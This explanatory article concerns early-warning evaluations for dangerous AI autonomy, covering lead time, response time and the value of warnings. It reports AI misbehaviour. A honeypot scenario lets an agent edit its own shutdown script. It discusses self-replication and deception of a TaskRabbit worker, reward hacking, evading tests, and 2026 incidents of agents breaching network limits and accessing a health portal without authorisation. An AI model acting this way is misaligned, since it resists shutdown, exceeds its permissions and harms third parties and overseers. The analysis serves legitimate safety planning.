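# Lead time and the value of early-warning evaluations for dangerous AI autonomy

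## Early-warning evaluations and the time they leave to act

An early-warning evaluation is a test meant to give notice before an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches a dangerous level of ability. These systems are general-purpose models, mostly language models, that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train on very large amounts of data. Developers increasingly run them as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to work through tasks in many steps with little human help. Training gives these models abilities that nobody designed into them and that their developers often fail to foresee, so developers have to test a model to find out what it can do. Finding out late does little harm for most abilities, but for a few, the harmful step may already have happened by the time a test confirms the ability.

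*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its present form. It proposed that developers study weaker models for early signs of trouble before a large training run and keep testing at intervals during the run. Shevlane (2023) presented the proposal to a wider public in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, on the website of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In the same year, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, put forward the idea of written safety policies for developers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first pilot began that September, and METR has since counted twelve developers with such a policy.

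### Capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do when testers make it try, from propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. They called the second kind "alignment evaluations".

Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, ran an early capability evaluation for autonomy that tested how far each model could spread by itself. Shevlane and colleagues write that a model with this ability could break out of the computer environment it runs in, earn money through online piecework or ransomware, rent cloud computers with the proceeds and operate many other AI systems there. The testers had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs. Because the testers had set the model to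 work, the messages were evidence of a skill but did not show whether the model would ever deceive anyone unprompted.

To learn about that, testers can build a honeypot, a situation in which the system could do harm, apparently without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent halfway through a long job finds an email saying that its operators will shut it down at noon. The same folder holds the shutdown script, which the agent has permission to edit but no instructions about. The testers then observe what it does. Asking the agent about shutdown is a poor substitute, as Shevlane and colleagues explain, because it may say it doesn't object and still behave differently when it gets a convincing chance to prevent one.

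With either sort of test, a result that indicates danger is easier to trust than one that doesn't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that success in a capability evaluation proves the ability, while failure may only mean that the testers did not know how to bring it out. Bad behaviour in a honeypot exposes a bad tendency, but good behaviour could come from a system that had recognised the test.

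### What dangerous autonomy covers

Autonomy here means the ability to pursue long tasks without human help. The dangerous kind covers AI research, self-replication (including getting the money and computers it requires) and action against instructions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which can combine self-replication with action against instructions.

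Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published rules for severe AI risks, sets levels for two of these strands. A model reaches the level for action against instructions when it understands its own situation, and can get round basic oversight, well enough that Google can no longer rule out its "significantly undermining human control". AI research has two levels. At the lower level, the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. At the higher level, a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

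AI research is on the list because it could shorten the time left to act, even though a model that does it well may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Google reasons that anyone with a model at the higher level and enough computing power could reach much stronger capabilities in a short time. Current systems are some way from that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI describes humans as still central to the work.

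### The timeline

Five events determine whether a warning is useful. A sign of dangerous autonomy becomes detectable, meaning that a good enough test would pick it up. Someone runs such a test and gets a worrying result, which is the warning. The evaluators confirm the result by rerunning the test, checking the records for faults or cheating, and perhaps asking outsiders. The developer chooses and completes its protective measures. At some point, someone also makes the irreversible decision, a step whose harmful consequences nobody can undo.

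Lead time is the time from the warning to the last moment at which a response can still work. That means the last moment by which the measures must be in place, not the last moment to begin on them, so on this timeline lead time ends at the irreversible decision. Response time runs from the same warning to the completed response, and it includes confirmation and deliberation as well as the work itself. Writing *w* for the date of the warning, *r* for the date on which the response is complete and *d* for the date of the irreversible decision:

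lead time *L* = *d* − *w*

response time *R* = *r* − *w*

The basic condition is that *L* ≥ *R*, which comes to the same thing as *r* falling no later than *d*.

A correct warning can easily come too late, as a hypothetical timeline shows. The sign becomes detectable on 1 January, but the developer tests quarterly and its next test is on 1 March. Confirming the result takes until 1 April. The developer then needs until 1 August to monitor its agents more closely and better secure the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy to steal the model). But it plans to let the successor model run much of its research unsupervised from 1 July. Counting from the test, lead time is four months and response time is five, so the measures arrive a month late. Had the test run on 1 January, the same response would have finished on 1 June.

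The timing can also fail before the developer begins to respond. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which the gap between the warning sign and the danger is shorter than the evaluators expected, so the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. In a worse case they describe, a single improvement produces both the sign and the danger. More frequent testing, which would have been enough for the developer in the hypothetical example, cannot help in this case because no time separates the sign from the danger.

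A developer that controls the irreversible decision can postpone it. Google DeepMind (2024) promised, when it announced its first framework, to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level. If a model reached that level before the protective measures were ready, then under the framework, Google DeepMind was to pause further development or deployment, or add safeguards such as more precise tests. A pause moves *d* later. It works for a release or a training run, but not for weights that somebody has already copied. With autonomy, the decision may also come earlier than people expect. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful model with bad tendencies and using it internally could lead to loss of control before the developer considers public release.

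Lead time, the time a warning leaves to act, is different from a developer's lead over its rivals, which is the number of months a competitor would need to catch up. A company can be a year ahead of everyone and have a lead time of two weeks if it tested late and its next model is about to cross the danger threshold. A company far behind may have a long lead time because it can watch what happens to the leader. But a developer with a comfortable lead over its rivals loses less by postponing the irreversible decision.

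### Thresholds and the distance to them

Nobody knows these dates in advance, but evaluators can observe how capable a model is, so in practice they lay out the timeline as levels of capability. The danger threshold, which Google calls a "critical capability level", is the level at which stronger protection must already be in place. The alert threshold is a lower level, set beforehand by the developer, that triggers the warning when a model reaches it. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer, and each developer chooses its own. Google sets its alert thresholds so that an alert means a model may reach the danger threshold before the next full assessment. After an alert, the company must judge how near the danger is and draw up a response plan. This is a loose form of if-then commitment (a promise to delay work if a system shows capability X and measure Y is not yet in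 place). If Google judges that the danger is still distant and the risk acceptable, the plan may be to revise the alert threshold.

All of this assumes that the test result is close to what the model can do. The difference between the two, called the elicitation gap, can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work. The model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An evaluator with an alert threshold of 50% would have seen no cause for alarm in the original result. METR advises testers to look for failures that are easy to fix, correct for them, and make a rough allowance for later improvements, but concedes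 that the result may still be too low or too high.

Autonomy is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, generally 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Very few other measures can be converted so directly into a date. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. If that pace held, a model would reach a danger threshold at four times today's horizon after two doublings, or eight months.

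The conversion is only as good as the tasks behind it. For its November 2026 update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, a job that takes judgement, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the chart suggests and grow more slowly. If he is right, an alarm based on the chart will tend to go off early, which wastes money and damages credibility but does not reduce lead time. A late alarm would be worse. In an early release of its autonomy tasks, some of which would take an experienced person a week, METR thought it fairly unlikely that models would outgrow the set prematurely. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these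 capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far greater capability, and a fast takeoff would take months or less. Any acceleration shortens lead time but does little to change response time. If the rate of progress doubles, the eight months become four, but the security work and the board meetings take as long as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate was a factor of 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority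 of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways. A separate and harder objection is that a fast takeoff might leave too little time for any warning to help.

### The premise chain

A warning that a system has become capable does not settle how likely a catastrophe is. For that, analysts can use a premise chain, which estimates the risk as a product of the probabilities of successive conditions. The system must be capable of causing the catastrophe, it must be inclined to, it must get the opportunity, and nobody must stop it:

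P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(inclined, if capable) × P(opportunity, if capable and inclined) × P(not stopped, if all of these hold)

With the illustrative values 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.01. If an autonomy test establishes that the system is capable, P(capable) rises to 1 and the estimate doubles to 0.02. If a test could show convincingly that the system is incapable, the product would fall to about zero whatever the other values were. A finding of incapability is therefore very attractive to a developer, but the elicitation gap undermines this finding most.

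Capability tests of autonomy help estimate P(capable), and propensity tests help estimate P(inclined). Opportunity and stopping depend on the safeguards around the system, which testers probe in other ways, such as by attacking them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* similarly divides the risk into means, motive and opportunity, where opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models of February and March 2026. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The companies could redact non-public information and could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it, so the report is weaker as a check on the companies than as a description of the risk.

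Researchers and developers disagree about how much a propensity test should count. Shevlane and colleagues proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or bad tendencies. In the autonomous case, this amounts to setting P(inclined) at 1. METR (2026) looked for evidence of motive, mostly in recorded incidents, models' cheating on METR's tasks and the incentives that training creates, but put little weight on propensity benchmarks. Google's framework gives propensity more weight, because a model at the level for stealth and situational awareness can count as acceptable if Google judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it a significant risk.

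The cautious position is stronger for now, because the factors are not independent. A model that is good at working out its situation and evading oversight is also better able to behave well in a honeypot and to avoid being stopped later. An improvement in that capability can therefore raise several factors at once while making the propensity result less informative. A developer can retrain a model to change its inclinations, but Barnett and Thiergart see no reliable way to verify that the retraining worked. The response to a warning must so rely mainly on limiting the model's opportunities and making it easier to stop, through better-guarded weights, narrower permissions for agents and closer monitoring.

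## Which decision the warning must precede, and how long a response takes

Lead time ends when the developer makes an irreversible decision, so the designers of an early-warning evaluation have to identify that decision. The five candidates usually come in this order: starting a training run, using the model inside the company, letting it direct AI research, releasing it to customers, and publishing its weights. Release to customers is the most familiar deadline, but it suits evaluations for customer misuse much better than evaluations for autonomy.

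### What each decision makes permanent

Starting a training run looks easy to reverse. The developer can stop the run, delete the model or go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026, after noticing that the model had learned to earn rewards without doing the tasks. The company resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned to do this.

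Restoring a model from a checkpoint can't reverse anything the model has done outside the company. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would not put that model back into training, but the agent's requests had already gone outside the company's network. If the agent had been able to send out its own weights, a copy would have remained outside the company even after OpenAI deleted the original.

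Internal use gives the model access to more things. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes agents handling some of the troubleshooting that OpenAI's support teams used to do. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its staff, but finding out what the model changed takes longer, and the company may not know to look. Mediafax reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal while looking up public spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later.

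The decision to let a model direct AI research is harder to date. OpenAI, as quoted in Fortune (2026), says people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. A company could hand these choices to a model one at a time without ever making a decision that looked momentous. It could formally take the choices back later, but it could not undo what the model's research had already produced, and its staff might no longer understand the work well enough to judge the successor models.

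Another reason to treat this handover as irreversible is that afterward a developer can no longer tell how much time its next warning will give it. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that once AI systems automate AI research, it becomes difficult to put any upper limit on the rate of progress and hard to rule out any other dangerous ability. An evaluator therefore needs a concrete event to mark the handover, such as the first large training run whose design no person has reviewed. Otherwise the deadline can pass without anyone noticing.

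Release is partly reversible as long as the model runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can close accounts, withdraw the model or open it up in stages. OpenAI, for example, planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities of its model Astra to a group of testers at first. But a developer cannot undo an attack a customer has carried out or retrieve instructions a customer has saved.

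A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open model indefinitely for more safety tests, explaining that weights can't be recalled once they are out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. Theft of the weights has the same result, but at a time the developer does not choose.

### Why release comes too late for autonomy

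Misuse requires a malicious user, and before release only employees and selected testers have access to the model. A warning is therefore early enough for most purposes if it leaves time to put safeguards in place before launch. The exception is theft of the model's weights, so protection against theft has to be ready as soon as a dangerous model exists.

An autonomous model can cause harm without a malicious user. The danger that it will act against instructions or copy itself begins when it first has the ability to do so and some way to reach other computers, and it may have both during training. The danger from automated AI research also begins inside the company, possibly with a model the company never intends to sell.

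OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires sufficient safeguards before a model at the "High" level is deployed. A model at the "Critical" level must have them during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. OpenAI applied the stricter rule in *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. The company accepted that safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions must cover internal development as well as release.

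Coverage of autonomy was patchy, however. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed AI self-improvement among the risks the company tracks against set levels, but left long-range autonomy and self-replication in a group still under research. To be tracked, a risk had to meet five criteria, including that its harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Self-replication seems to meet that criterion clearly, so it presumably failed another, perhaps measurability.

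A model that has only just begun training can do nothing dangerous, so treating the start of every training run as irreversible would go too far. A developer that needed full protection before each run would also set up a lot of protection it didn't use. For self-replication and action against instructions, a more workable deadline falls during the run, before a model that may be near the danger threshold gets tools or a route to other systems. For AI research, the deadline is the handover of decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. That gives an evaluator two dated decisions before the model reaches the outside world, but the first, the move to internal deployment, still comes after the training in which the September agent got out.

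### Finding the last moment for a particular measure

Different protective measures stop working at different times, so even a well-chosen decision gives only a rough deadline. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the last usable moment for each measure. They wrote it for governments, but a developer could follow the same steps.

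The raters divide a crisis scenario into a sequence of points in time. For a given measure, they start at the earliest point and ask whether the scenario has created a need for the measure yet, whether a well-meaning government that already had it would know to use it and agree to do so, and whether the measure would reach its target. If any answer is no, they move to the next point and ask again. The measure starts to make sense at the first point where all three answers are yes. The raters then judge how effective it would be at that point, how much harm it would do to others, and whether the response would fail without it.

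The raters judge feasibility at a later point in the scenario, the last one before delay would make the measure less effective or more harmful. They do this because acting early tends to work better and cost less, but acting late leaves more time to improvise. They then ask whether a competent government could have the measure working by that point without having prepared for it specifically. If not, the government has to build it in advance.

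Suppose a model copies itself onto rented cloud computers on day 0, and the measure is a legal order to shut those computers down. The developer tells the government on day 2. On day 5 all the copies are still with one domestic provider, but by day 9 they have spread to providers abroad. The order is needed from day 0, but day 2 is the earliest usable point because officials know nothing before then. The order is much less effective by day 9, so the raters assess feasibility at day 5, which is *d* for this measure in the earlier notation. If officials would need two weeks to establish their legal powers and find the right person at the provider, only a government that had done this beforehand could use the order. The real cut-off is between day 5 and day 9, and the raters could narrow it down by placing the points closer together.

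Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and put little weight on the numbers. They found a gap of 62% between the measures a government would need and those it could improvise in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some of the loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 measures at once, with no substitute for any of them. In those scenarios, the full response takes as long as the slowest measure takes to prepare.

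The method identifies what a government should have ready but, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, not what should trigger the investment. An early-warning evaluation could be that trigger if it gives notice far enough ahead of the last usable point.

### How long the parts of a response take

Responding to a warning involves confirming it, deciding what to do, implementing the measures, and getting any outside help or consent the plan requires. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give a rough idea of how long each part takes. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and they concern hacking ability and escaped agents more than AI research.

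OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule them out, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and on 1 September it announced that the model had reached that level. OpenAI acted before it had confirmation, announcing on 7 August that it was pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. An autonomy warning could well take longer to confirm, because Astra's testers could point to working attacks on real software, whereas a test of research ability may involve tasks that run for days and results whose quality is a matter of opinion.

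Deciding can be the shortest part of a response, though there is little evidence on this. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The company has not said how long this usually takes. Mediafax reports that in the emergency of 20 September, an alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. According to IT之家, OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This removes a technical delay but does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the order.

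The best evidence is on how long implementation takes. OpenAI first paused training after the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it paused again after 20 September. The second pause ended on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a pause (Nolan, 2026), and it had also done two long pieces of repair work in the spring. Much of the training the companies paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks.

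| What the company stopped or changed | Dates in 2026 | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Start not public; announced 18 August | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | From 20 July at the earliest to 28 August | Up to 39 days | Help Net Security; OpenAI |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | The Tribune |
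| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Summer; some still paused on 31 August | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: all changes to its training environments | April | Roughly a month | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: company-wide security work | Early April to early summer, for most teams | Two to three months | Anthropic |

The 39 days are an upper estimate. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not reply to questions about when the two-week slowdown began, so the time is counted from the day the company shut down part of its training systems.

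The two-week figure that OpenAI's announcement made prominent is the wrong one to plan with, because the protective work went on well after that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the post that disclosed the pause, said that the company's largest run was still on hold and that many of Astra's other workloads were waiting for stronger security. For that episode, 39 days is closer to the truth. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means laboratories give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that is. Restarting the less dangerous work first, as OpenAI did, is compatible with this, provided the irreversible step stays on hold until the end.

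The figures also don't measure how long a thorough response would have taken. A company under commercial pressure may restart too soon, and outsiders have little way to tell. The 11 days covered repairs by a company that had spent much of the summer on the same kind of problem, so a developer facing its first serious warning would probably take longer.

Anthropic's spring security work is probably the best guide to a large response. The company reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, stopped most work on new features and let teams return to their old jobs only when they had met set criteria, which took most of them until early summer. Few developers could do this on the same scale. Painter mentions frontier companies with fewer than 30 employees. A company that small might have to halt its research and move everyone onto security.

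### Security against states

Some protective measures have no credible completion date. A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute, which Painter describes as very influential on developers' policies, grades security in levels. The third level, SL3, is strong enough to deter non-state hacking groups, and the levels above it are meant to deter states. Painter says experts disagree about how far that is possible and how long a company could hold out against a state determined to steal its weights.

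Painter thinks a developer might need this protection once a model can automate AI research. That danger could leave the least time to respond, yet the protection has the least certain completion date. Anthropic improved its defences in two to three months, but did not claim that they would keep out a state. A plan to secure the weights against states after a warning therefore has no usable value for *r*, and a developer that means to rely on such security has to start on it before any test gives an alarm. If it hasn't, the only honest response to the warning is to put off making the model.

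### Bringing others along

A developer can pause its own training without asking anyone. When a response involves other organisations, its speed also depends on how quickly they act, though sometimes the developer causes the delay. OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion on 11 August and informed the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days later. Independent checking is also slow. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. If a plan requires outside verification before going ahead,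 the response time should include the time needed for that verification.

Legislation is slower still. California's governor signed SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, a little over three months later. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027, about a year later, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Neither interval includes the drafting and the votes. A legislature that began work on the day of a warning would almost certainly finish after the irreversible decision, so any legal power the response depends on must exist before the warning. Mengesha and colleagues add that these laws presume an authority able to act on the reports it receives. An official who learns of an escaped model, for example, would need the power to order computers switched off.

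### Adding up the response time

If each part of a response waits for the one before it, response time is the sum:

*R* = confirming + deciding + implementing + bringing others along

With 25 days to confirm, an assumed 3 to decide, 39 to implement and 30 to inform a government, *R* is 97 days. These durations come from different incidents, so the total is only a rough guide. The developer could instead decide within 3 days of the unconfirmed warning, then start on the protective measures and contact the government at once while its evaluators keep checking the result. *R* would then fall to 42 days, which is the 3 days to decide plus the 39 to implement, the longest of the parallel steps.

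OpenAI did something like this with Astra when it paused some internal work 25 days before it confirmed the danger. Acting before confirmation saves a lot of time, and for a warning about autonomy that may determine whether the response comes soon enough. But the developer will sometimes stop work, move engineers and alarm a government over a result that turns out to be wrong.

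## Calculating what a warning is worth

To decide whether to act on a warning or wait for confirmation, a developer has to estimate what the warning is worth. The usual measure is value of information, which is how much a piece of evidence is expected to improve the outcome of a decision.

*The Value of Information in War* credits value-of-information theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who worked it out in 1966, and illustrates it with an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going out without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, it makes sense to buy one when there is no forecast. With a perfect forecast, the owner would buy an umbrella only if rain was coming, at an expected cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. The forecast is worth nothing to someone who would buy the umbrella anyway, or to someone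 who hears it after the rain has ruined the suit.

### The extra value of waiting

Information that arrives before a decision is worth more when the decision is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher showed this for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. The OECD calls the extra value "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

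Suppose a dam would be worth 10 and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances. The valley's expected value is 9, so building now looks slightly better than keeping the valley. But if a survey next year will show what the valley is worth, the government can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 18 and build the dam if it isn't. That plan is worth 14 on average, or 4 more than building now. If a year's delay costs less than 4, the government should wait.

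The OECD stresses that quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A developer that pauses before an irreversible step gains this value only if its evaluators use the pause to learn something. The pause may still be useful for finishing protective measures, but that is a different benefit.

### A formula for one warning

Suppose a developer is about to hand its research decisions to a new AI system and can test the system first. The value of the test depends on six quantities:

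- *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, meaning that it will cause the loss unless the developer responds in time.
- *L* is the size of that loss. (The letter stood for lead time earlier. Here lead time comes in through *q*.)
- *c* is the cost of responding, including the delay.
- *s* is the detection rate, the chance that the test gives a warning if the system is dangerous.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that it gives a warning if the system is safe.
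- *q* is the chance that the response finishes in time, or in other words that lead time is at least as long as response time.

Assume that without a test the developer would proceed. The test then makes a difference in two cases. With probability *ps* the system is dangerous and the test detects it, so the developer pays *c* and avoids the loss with probability *q*. With probability (1 − *p*)*f* the system is safe and the developer pays *c* for nothing. In all other cases it proceeds as it would have done anyway. Compared with proceeding untested, the test is therefore worth

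*ps*(*qL* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*fc*

and never less than zero, because the developer can ignore a warning that isn't worth acting on.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Take *p* = 0.1, *L* = 100, *c* = 12, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. The value is then 8*q* − 2.04. The test is worth 5.96 if the response always finishes in time, and nothing if *q* is below about 0.26. False alarms are slightly more common than true ones, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 10% to only 47%. Responding to a warning therefore prevents an expected loss of 47*q*, which must exceed the cost of 12 for the test to be worth anything.

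### How well anyone knows the error rates

Measuring the detection rate *s* properly would require a collection of systems already known to be dangerous, which nobody should build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, so *s* is below 1 by an unknown amount.

A test can also raise a false alarm when the model doesn't have to work out the answer itself. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a test meant to measure whether a model can discover security flaws. If the flaw was in the training data, or the model can look it up online, success shows only that the model can exploit a known flaw. An autonomy test in which a model must copy software to a new server could go wrong in the same way if the instructions were on the web.

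*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a broader criticism by Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is likely to be safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. This can be reconciled with Barnett and Thiergart's point that success proves an ability and failure may not disprove it, because they ask whether the ability exists and Righetti asks whether it is enough to cause harm. An evaluator has to allow for both problems, since poor elicitation lowers *s* and a task much easier than the real danger raises *f*.

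People can disagree about *p* even when the measurements are accurate. METR (2025) noted significant disagreement about what measurements of AI research ability imply. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether to respond.

### Waiting for a warning or acting without one

A developer can also respond without testing. With the numbers above, this prevents an expected loss of 10 at a cost of 12, so proceeding is better. If the loss is 150, responding immediately prevents an expected loss of 15 and is worth 3, if the response is always in time. Testing and waiting for a warning is then worth 12*q* − 2.04, so responding immediately is better if the developer puts *q*, its chance of responding to a warning in time, below 0.42.

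The test's value also depends on what the developer would do without it. At *q* = 1, testing is worth 9.96 more than proceeding untested but only 6.96 more than acting at once. Howard's measure is the smaller figure because it compares the test with the best choice available without it. Testing also adds a risk for a developer that would otherwise have acted at once, because the test misses a fifth of dangerous systems and the developer will proceed after a clean result.

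The table goes back to a loss of 100 and varies *p* as well as *q*.

| Chance of finishing in time (*q*) | Proceed untested if *p* is below | Test and respond to a warning if *p* is between | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.7% | 1.7% and 38% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 2.2% and 24% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.8% and 16% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 7.7% | 7.7% and 13% | 13% |

Testing is the best choice only in the middle range, which narrows from both ends as *q* falls and disappears when *q* is about 0.23. If lead time is too short to keep *q* above that value, the developer has to decide based on its prior estimate of the danger. A larger safety buffer raises *q*, and a fast takeoff lowers it.

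*p* is the quantity people know least about. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not chance, and compares it to a die that someone has only partly seen. One side has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and a single figure would hide that range. If a developer can only say that *p* lies between 1% and 30%, then at *q* = 0.8 the table supports all three choices.

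If a measure costs little enough, taking it at once is better than waiting for a warning. Suppose it costs 2 instead of 12 and would still prevent the loss of 100. With *p* = 0.1, taking it at once is worth 8, while waiting is worth at most 7.66, even if the warning always comes in time. Low-cost measures, such as removing permissions an agent doesn't need, should therefore not wait for a test. Warnings are most useful for deciding whether to take high-cost measures.

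### An early weak test against a late accurate one

Accurate tests often take more time. Suppose a developer can choose between a rough test early in training and a much more accurate one shortly before the irreversible decision. The table compares the two across 1,000 systems, 100 of them dangerous, with *L* = 100 and *c* = 12.

| | Weak early test | Accurate late test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*s*) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
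| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chance of finishing in time (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dangerous systems detected | 60 | 95 |
| Dangerous systems stopped in time | 54 | 19 |
| False alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Value per system | 2.52 | 0.54 |

Although three quarters of the early test's warnings are false, it is worth more than four times as much as the late test. The late test would need a *q* of about 0.41 to match it. Raising the response cost doesn't make the late test the better one either, because its value falls to zero at a cost of about 17, while the early test keeps some value until 22.5.

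In a similar problem from ecology, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning Back from the Brink*, simulated a fishery that could collapse abruptly and tested whether statistical signs, such as more variable fish numbers, would give managers enough notice. The signs increased sharply only once the collapse had begun, which was often too late to avert it. Managers who could reduce angling quickly could act late and still prevent the collapse, but restoring a developed shoreline takes years, so managers who relied on it had to start well before the collapse. The study shows how a sign can become clear because the change is already under way, though it simulated only one kind of ecosystem and gives no lead times for AI.

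The same reasoning applies to confirming a warning before acting on it. The steps in the previous section took 97 days when done one after another and 42 days when done in parallel. Suppose lead time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120 days. Then *q* is 0.19 for the 97-day response and 0.65 for the 42-day response. If confirmation cuts false alarms from 10% to 2% without discarding any true warnings, the 97-day response is worth 0.36 and the 42-day response is worth 3.16.

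Confirmation can still be worthwhile if it is quick. In this example, it saves 0.86 by avoiding unnecessary responses, but each day of delay loses about 0.07 because some responses come too late. A check that delays the response by more than 13 days therefore loses more than it saves. OpenAI's confirmation of Astra's cyber capabilities took 25 days. A developer does better still by starting the response at once and stopping if the warning proves false, because a false warning then incurs only part of *c*.

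### Which link of the premise chain to test

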